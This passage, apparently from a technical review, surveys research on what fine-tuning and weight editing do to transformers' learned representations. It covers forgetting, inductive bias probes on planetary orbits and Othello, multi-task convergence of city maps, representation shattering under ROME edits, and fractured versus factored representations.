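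They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered on its own. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful. Removing a single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts here too, while removing a random direction had no effect. The facts were therefore still in the weights, even when further training would not have brought them back. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and they expect the recovery driven by normalization to be weaker on real data.

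### When fine-tuning erases an ability

The slow decline in these experiments is more likely to be real erasure, because it changes each fact separately. Models can also lose the ability to learn from their prompts, which the grid models need because every prompt describes a new layout. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses this loss mathematically.

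They used a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the exponential in the usual formula. Each task has a hidden vector θ with d components, and the answer to an input x is

y = θᵀx + noise

After pretraining on many tasks, the model can estimate a new task θ from examples in the prompt. Lee and colleagues worked out the effect of fine-tuning it to solve one task, θ₀, with no examples in the prompt. They expressed the errors in terms of E = θ₀ᵀΣθ₀, where Σ describes how the inputs vary. E is the error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of a model that always answers zero.

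| Training | Error on θ₀ without examples | Error on θ₀ with examples | Error on the opposite task, −θ₀, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | E | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all attention weights | 0 | E | E |
| Fine-tuning only the value matrix | 2E/(d + 4) | E/(d + 4)² | E/(d + 4)² |
| Value matrix, also training with examples of θ₀ | 2E/(d + 4) | 0 | 4E/(d + 4)² |

The table leaves out the noise and assumes unlimited examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning all the weights solves the new task perfectly but makes the examples useless, even for that task. Updating only the value matrix, which determines what attention copies, avoids most of this damage. With d = 20, the model's error is about 8 per cent of E without examples and 0.2 per cent with them. Adding examples of θ₀ to the training removes the remaining error on θ₀ but quadruples the error on the opposite task.

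These results describe weights that minimise the fine-tuning loss exactly, so a short training run may do less damage. They also suggest that the content of the fine-tuning prompts matters a great deal. SP-RW still had to work out a new layout from every prompt, so losing that ability would have raised its loss. If researchers had fine-tuned the route model on one fixed grid and left out the walk, it might have lost the ability entirely.

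### Old components with new connections

A model can also keep its components but connect them differently. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies found unchanged mechanisms because they used tasks the models could already do. Wang and Hu's team fine-tuned language models on arithmetic tasks the models initially did badly, such as finding the least common multiple of two numbers. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, they identified the circuit at each stage as the 5 per cent of connections that mattered most. Relative to the size of the original circuit, connections changed two to three times as much as components, mostly in the middle layers.

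Some of this difference may come from the method. A component presumably stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so many connections can change while the components stay the same. Also, when a model gets the answers wrong, its circuit describes how it produces wrong answers, and we shouldn't expect fine-tuning to preserve that. SP-RW is similar, since its parent failed completely on most of the walk lengths used for fine-tuning.

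A small student project shows that a model can keep more than it needs to fit its fine-tuning data. In *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*, Wang, Westover and Zhao trained a transformer to give the distance between nodes 1 and 2 in graphs of up to 15 nodes. They then fine-tuned it to give the distance from node 1 to other nodes on the shortest path to node 2, using only graphs of up to seven nodes. Fine-tuning took about a hundredth as many epochs as the original training.

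The new ability carried over to the larger graphs. For targets with familiar labels, the mean squared error was 0.10, or a typical error of about a third of a step. The model must have used something from its original training, because the fine-tuning data contained no graphs that large. It failed badly when the target could be any node, with errors of 47 to 73. Many of those targets may have had no route from node 1. The researchers assigned such cases a large distance, and none occurred in fine-tuning, so the failure doesn't show that the model lacked information about nodes away from the path.

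### What does the model extrapolate from?

These experiments all measure what happens to an old ability during fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues instead use fine-tuning to find out what a model learned in its original training. They call this method the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. If a model has learned the true structure of its world, it should use that structure to generalize from a few examples of a new task.

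The simplest version of the test uses random labels for places on a line. It gives one score for respecting state (giving the same answer to sequences that end in the same state) and another for distinguishing state (giving different answers when the states differ). A model that always gives the same answer would do well on the first score, so both are needed. The version for continuous worlds measures how well a model's answer for one sequence predicts its answer for another, and compares the result with that of a model given the true state.

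The main example is planetary motion. A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star, and it predicted their next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The model was then fine-tuned on 100 small data sets, each with a target that was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. After fine-tuning, it often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and it gave different answers for orbits with similar states.

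A second test asked for the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Even after training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't include the distance at all. A model that received the true state led to Newton's law every time.

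Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer learned separate heuristics instead of one physical law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to two choices in the set-up. The first is how the model receives positions, which it needs to work out the force on a planet. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the model had to learn which tokens were close together in space. In the model they released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Over a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 units. Rarely used tokens far from the star may account for much of this error, and later layers may have computed positions more accurately.

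The other choice is how much of the past the model can see. Newton's laws need only the last two positions to predict the next one. A model that sees a long stretch of orbit can instead fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates and varied the number of earlier positions they could see:

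| Best linear probe (R²) | 2 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models with long contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, so the training objective did not favor Newton's method. A model can therefore fail a test for one world model because it has learned a different one that suits its task better. But this is only indirect evidence about the original transformer, because Liu and colleagues changed the data, the loss and the input format as well as the context. They also relied on linear probes alone. Applying the inductive bias probe to their two kinds of model could test their explanation.

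The force test may also require information that the orbits barely contain. A planet's acceleration is Gm₂/r², where m₂ is the mass of the star, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow almost the same orbit even though the forces on them differ. In principle, the star's movement reveals the planet's mass, but Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units, and each interval in the data is about 0.014 units wide. Even a model that had learned Newton's laws could therefore misjudge the strength of the force in an unfamiliar system. This doesn't explain why the formulas failed to show the right dependence on distance, or why the model did badly in our own solar system, where it had been trained on some of the true forces.

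The Othello results suggest a more general problem, which is that the probe doesn't measure only how much a model knows about the board. A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing between boards, while a transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. One possible reason for the untrained model's high scores is that games that reach the same board often contain the same moves in a different order, so a model can treat them alike without working out the board.

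Training on games may also have lowered the second score by teaching the model to group boards with the same legal moves. Such a model can still represent the whole board, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues showed that their Othello model used its board representation to choose moves. The inductive bias probe instead measures whether the model uses that representation for a new task. Across the models that Vafa and colleagues compared, the scores correlated with success on new tasks, such as deciding which player has more discs. A low score is therefore a useful warning that fine-tuning may not transfer well, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks a board representation or just doesn't use it for the new task.

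## Do different tasks build the same map, and can new places be added to it?

Fine-tuning can also test whether a model that already has a good map adds new places to it. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) ran this test on small transformers that had learned to answer geometry questions about real cities without ever receiving coordinates. Models trained on several kinds of question developed similar maps, but some kinds of fine-tuning failed to add new cities to those maps.

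### Seven tasks, one world

The world consists of 5,075 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, laid out on a flat map. Each city has a random number for a name, so the name gives no hint of the location. Park generated a million lines of training text for each of seven tasks. Two lines look like this:

dist(c_865,c_4879)=769

compass(c_1234,c_5678)=NE

The map's unit is a tenth of a degree, so the first two cities are 76.9 degrees apart. The models have six layers, process the text one character at a time and are trained to predict each next token across the whole line. The loss function, the mask and the world therefore stay the same, and only the task changes.

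Park trained a model on each task alone and used principal component analysis to see how it arranged the cities in its hidden states:

| Task | Input | Answer | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 cities | Number | Threads |
| Triangle area | 3 cities | Number | Arcs |
| Angle | 3 cities | 0 to 180 degrees | Surface |
| Perimeter | Several cities | Number | Surface |
| Compass | 2 cities | One of 8 directions | Separate regional clusters |
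| Inside (is a city within the outline of the others?) | 1 city and a group | True or false | Diffuse |
| Crossing (do two line segments cross?) | 4 cities | True or false | Task not learned |

These arrangements differed much more between tasks than between runs of the same task. In the distance, angle and compass models, the arrangement was essentially fixed after about 15 per cent of training, although accuracy kept improving.

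Yet a linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from every model except the one trained on crossing. The threads and clusters show only the strongest directions of variation, and the coordinates can lie in weaker ones.

The tasks don't require these shapes. Rotating or mirroring the map doesn't change distances or angles, and enlarging it doesn't change angles. But the map stays flat in every case, so these changes can't explain the threads. The clusters are easier to explain, because a city's region is usually enough to give its direction from a distant city. A model trained on compass questions can therefore get many answers right before it has learned exact positions.

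### Measuring how alike two maps are

To compare models, Park used a score called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table with one row per city, containing that city's hidden state in the first model, and let Y be the same table for the second model. After subtracting the average row from each table, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ give the similarity of every pair of cities in each model. The score compares these similarities:

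CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if K and L are proportional. Rotating or enlarging a model's whole arrangement doesn't change CKA, but stretching it in one direction does. For example, if four cities lie at the corners of a square, a model that stores both coordinates and a model that stores only the east–west one have a CKA of 0.71. Two models can therefore have a fairly high CKA even though one has lost half the map, or a low CKA because they contain the same coordinates at different strengths.

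Among the tasks that models could learn alone, similarity scores between single-task models were as low as 0.48, and models trained on the distance task were the least similar to the rest. Park calls such a task *divergent*. When each model learned two tasks, all scores exceeded 0.84, and models with no task in common reached about 0.85. A third task raised similarity little. Models trained on the same two tasks from different random starts also became more alike, so part of the convergence comes from less chance variation between training runs.

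The convergence could also come from training on more varied data. Every model trained on 42 million lines in total, but each task had a fixed set of one million, so a two-task model trained on twice as many different lines as a single-task model and repeated each half as often. Training single-task models on two million different lines would show how much of the convergence comes from the second task.

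Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models should converge because training on more tasks requires them to capture more information about the same underlying reality. Park's experiment tests this argument. The city models do converge, but the proposed reason fits less well, since almost all the single-task models already contained the coordinates. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, which uses the same kind of city tasks, suggests that models converge because multi-task training strengthens maps they already have. Linear maps existed in all the models, and training on several tasks made them stronger until they dominated the principal components. With all seven tasks, a world map appeared without any probe.

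There is some theoretical support for expecting different tasks to build the same map. In *When do neural networks learn world models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove that models with a bias towards simple functions can recover the hidden variables behind several tasks, even if each task depends on them in a complicated way. This result is sensitive to the architecture. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel give a similar guarantee for agents that solve a family of classification tasks optimally, and show that these agents represent the hidden variables in nearly perpendicular directions.

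A second task can also determine whether a model learns the first at all. A model trained only to tell whether lines cross stayed near chance, but it learned to do so when trained on any other task as well. More practice can't explain this, because the two-task models had the same million crossing questions and spent only half their training on them.

The geometry of the task may explain this. The segments ab and cd cross only if c and d lie on opposite sides of the line through a and b, and a and b lie on opposite sides of the line through c and d. Knowing which side c is on barely helps without knowing the same about d. As with parity, a partial solution barely reduces the loss, so a model without a map gets a weak training signal, but it can first learn the map from another task.

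### Adding a hundred cities

Park then placed 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean and called them Atlantis. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks without these cities and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions about them from one task, or 100,000 from each of two tasks. The fine-tuning data also included 20,000 of the original lines to prevent forgetting and a few hundred lines per task to keep the model answering all seven kinds of question. The learning rate was a thirtieth of the original.

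If the model puts a new city in the right place on its shared map, it should be able to answer all seven kinds of question about that city. Park scored this from 0, for no improvement over the model before fine-tuning, to 1, for doing as well as on ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers, the score is

log(e₀ / e) / log(e₀ / e_c)

where e₀ is the error on the new cities before fine-tuning, e is the error afterwards, and e_c is the error on ordinary cities. If e₀ is 1,000 and e_c is 10, reducing the error to 100 gives a score of 0.5.

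For fine-tuning on two tasks, Park started from a simple prediction called the *best-teacher model*. Suppose that fine-tuning on angles alone raises the score on compass questions to 0.8, and fine-tuning on distances alone raises it to 0.3. Fine-tuning on both should then give 0.8, because the transformer still gets all the training that the better task provides, and the two tasks' answers never conflict.

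Park tested all 21 pairs of tasks, with four runs of each. The six pairs that include distance consistently scored below the prediction. Adding distance questions made the model perform worse than it did when fine-tuned on only the better of the two tasks.

The hidden states show a similar split. Park trained a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the new ones. The location errors were almost ten times as large after fine-tuning on pairs of tasks that included distance as after fine-tuning on other pairs. For example, the probe placed the new cities roughly where they belonged after fine-tuning on angle and compass, but couldn't locate them at all after fine-tuning on distance and perimeter.

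Park also trained a model with the invented Atlantis cities included from the start, to test whether the middle of an ocean is a hard place to represent. The probe located them as well as any other city, so the architecture can represent Atlantis, and the difficulty is in adding it later. The same problem with distance occurred in a model with about four times as many weights.

A lack of information can't be the reason either. Distances to three known cities are enough to fix a location, unless they lie on one line, and each new city appeared in about a thousand distance questions. Compass directions are much vaguer, but the model fine-tuned on angles and compass directions put the cities in the right area. The arithmetic of distances isn't an obvious cause, because a perimeter is a sum of distances, and task pairs that included perimeter did badly only when the other task was distance.

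### Using a map and changing it

Park's explanation is that training may change different parts of a network from the ones that produce its answers. The model may use one shared map to answer all seven kinds of question about familiar cities. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, changes whatever lowers the loss fastest, which may not be the map.

Suppose the answer to a distance question depends on m + 3p, where m is a coordinate on the shared map and p is a signal that only the distance task uses. For a new city, m is too low by 10, so the sum is too. A gradient step changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the answer, so p rises three times as much as m. The error disappears when m has risen by 1 and p by 3. The model now gives the right distance, but the city has moved only a tenth of the way to its proper place on the map. The model still gets the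 city wrong on tasks that depend on m alone.

This would explain why training on distance questions helps little with the other tasks. It doesn't fully explain why adding distance questions to a task that helps more does harm. That task should still produce errors until m is right, and those errors should keep moving the city. To prevent this, the distance questions would have to pull m in the wrong direction or make the other task depend on a separate signal too.

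Park did not identify any such signal, and describes the evidence as correlational. A task's divergence when trained alone only weakly predicted how well fine-tuning on it carried over to other tasks, and Park does not claim that making a task less divergent would help. Distance is also the only divergent task in the pair experiment, so one of its other properties could be responsible. A direct test would be to edit a new city's hidden state so that the probe outputs the city's true coordinates. If the model then answered the other six kinds of question correctly, it had failed at them before because fine-tuning did not change the city's place on the map.

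### Editing one fact

In Park's experiment, the existing map needed no correction. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when an edit changes a fact that belongs to a larger structure. Its world has 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, each with its own random order. A two-layer transformer learned from random walks in which each step names a relation, such as "three places anticlockwise on ring II", and then the entity found there.

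The model recalled between 94 and 99 per cent of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79 to 94 per cent of questions that used two-relation combinations absent from its training data. Its hidden states formed rings in the correct order.

The researchers then changed single facts with ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix W directly. It treats the matrix as a memory that turns an entity's key k into a value Wk. To give the key k* a new value v*, it changes W so that every key now gives

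Wk + (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C describes how keys vary. For k = k*, the fraction is 1 and the result is v*. For another entity, the fraction measures how much its key overlaps with k*. An overlap of 0.2 gives that entity a fifth of the change, although nobody meant to edit it. Here 2,048 entities share hidden states of only 24 numbers, so such overlaps are hard to avoid.

Nishi and colleagues moved the answer to a question by one to four places on its ring. They measured how much this damaged facts about a second ring, which the editing method was supposed to protect, and how much it changed the distances between the entities' hidden states. This second measure, the distortion, is ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖, where D and D* are the tables of distances before and after the edit.

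| Places moved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in recall, protected ring (percentage points) | −1.9 | −66.7 | −75.5 | −75.4 |
| Distortion | 1.8 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 27.3 |

The researchers call this *representation shattering*. A one-place move did little harm, but a two-place move destroyed most of the model's stored information about the ring.

Some damage may be unavoidable because the new fact contradicts the others. If entity 5 now follows entity 3, but all the other relations still put entity 4 between them, no ring fits every fact. But edits that corrected the model's mistakes also lowered recall by about 22 points on all three rings, even though they made the facts more consistent. Across these edits, distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues consider this good evidence, though not proof, that shattering causes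 the loss.

They found a similar effect in the 8-billion-weight language model Llama 3, whose hidden states arrange the months in a ring. They taught it wrong answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. Answers off by three months distorted the ring more than answers off by one, and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test more. Each model received 36 edits, so the result doesn't show what a single edit would do.

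In Nishi's experiments, changing one matrix with ROME damaged the map of existing places. Park found that fine-tuning on distances, with some of the old data mixed in, did not add the new places to the map. In both cases, the map worked well for answering questions but was hard to change.

### Are learned representations fractured?

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that this weakness is general. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with separate mechanisms, and entangled if changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate.

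Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. A small neural network draws each image by turning the coordinates of a pixel into a colour. They trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical. But the skull's left–right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network and persists, while in the trained network it is missing until the output. Changing one weight of the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. Such changes to the trained network distort the picture in ways that have no recognisable meaning.

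One objection is that the trained network might contain orderly features in combinations of neurons that nobody looked at. So Kumar and colleagues also examined the principal components and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network's skull image still fell apart, while the bred network's changed in meaningful ways.

Selection is a more serious problem for the comparison. Picbreeder's users chose among mutated pictures over many generations, which favored networks whose mutations looked coherent. That is close to the property the researchers later measured. The example proves that such networks exist, but it isn't evidence of how common fracture is in models trained on large and varied data. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls instead of one might unify the representation, but they did not test this.

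*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a general tendency to entangle. The researchers ran five independent random processes at once and combined their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the text revealed that there were five. Each process has a three-dimensional state space. Tracking all combinations would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. After next-token training, about 10 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's hidden states, and each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other, the models still separated them early in training, even though separating them made predictions worse.

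However, Shai and colleagues looked only at hidden states. Park's seven-task model also has an orderly map in its hidden states, but that didn't ensure that fine-tuning would use it. Kumar and colleagues are concerned with what happens when the weights change, and finding a separate subspace for each process doesn't show that.

Gradient descent may also be able to produce more regular representations than it usually does. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the hidden activity of the first, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. This gave more regular features in picture-drawing networks. A transformer trained this way on division modulo 97 also reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that regular representations might require open-ended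 search like Picbreeder's, which now seems less likely. Learning one task faster doesn't show that the model can take in new facts later.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, came closer to testing that. They built one network by hand to compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained others to compute |x|. They then fine-tuned each network on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot much less than the trained ones, but only if the slope changed in small steps. It lost its advantage when the new target was a sawtooth pattern, which doesn't fit the symmetry. Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained copies when the researchers repeatedly opened and closed the skull's mouth using only part of the picture.

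This test measures whether a network returns to its old state, which is easier than spreading a change to places it wasn't trained on. In the simplest symmetric network, w × (a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x)) with all three weights starting at 1, training on positive inputs changes w and a equally and never changes b. When the slope on the right has fallen to 0.25, w and a are both 0.5, so the slope on the left is 0.5 and the change has only partly carried over. Training back to a slope of 1 returns both weights to 1, so the network seems to have forgotten nothing.

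Another experiment by Lehman and Stanley is more relevant to Park's explanation. They added spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks, with connections too weak to change the pictures. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot during fine-tuning. The original mechanism was still there, but gradient descent could now lower the loss in other ways. Similarly, the distance task may let the city model lower its loss without moving a new city on the shared map.
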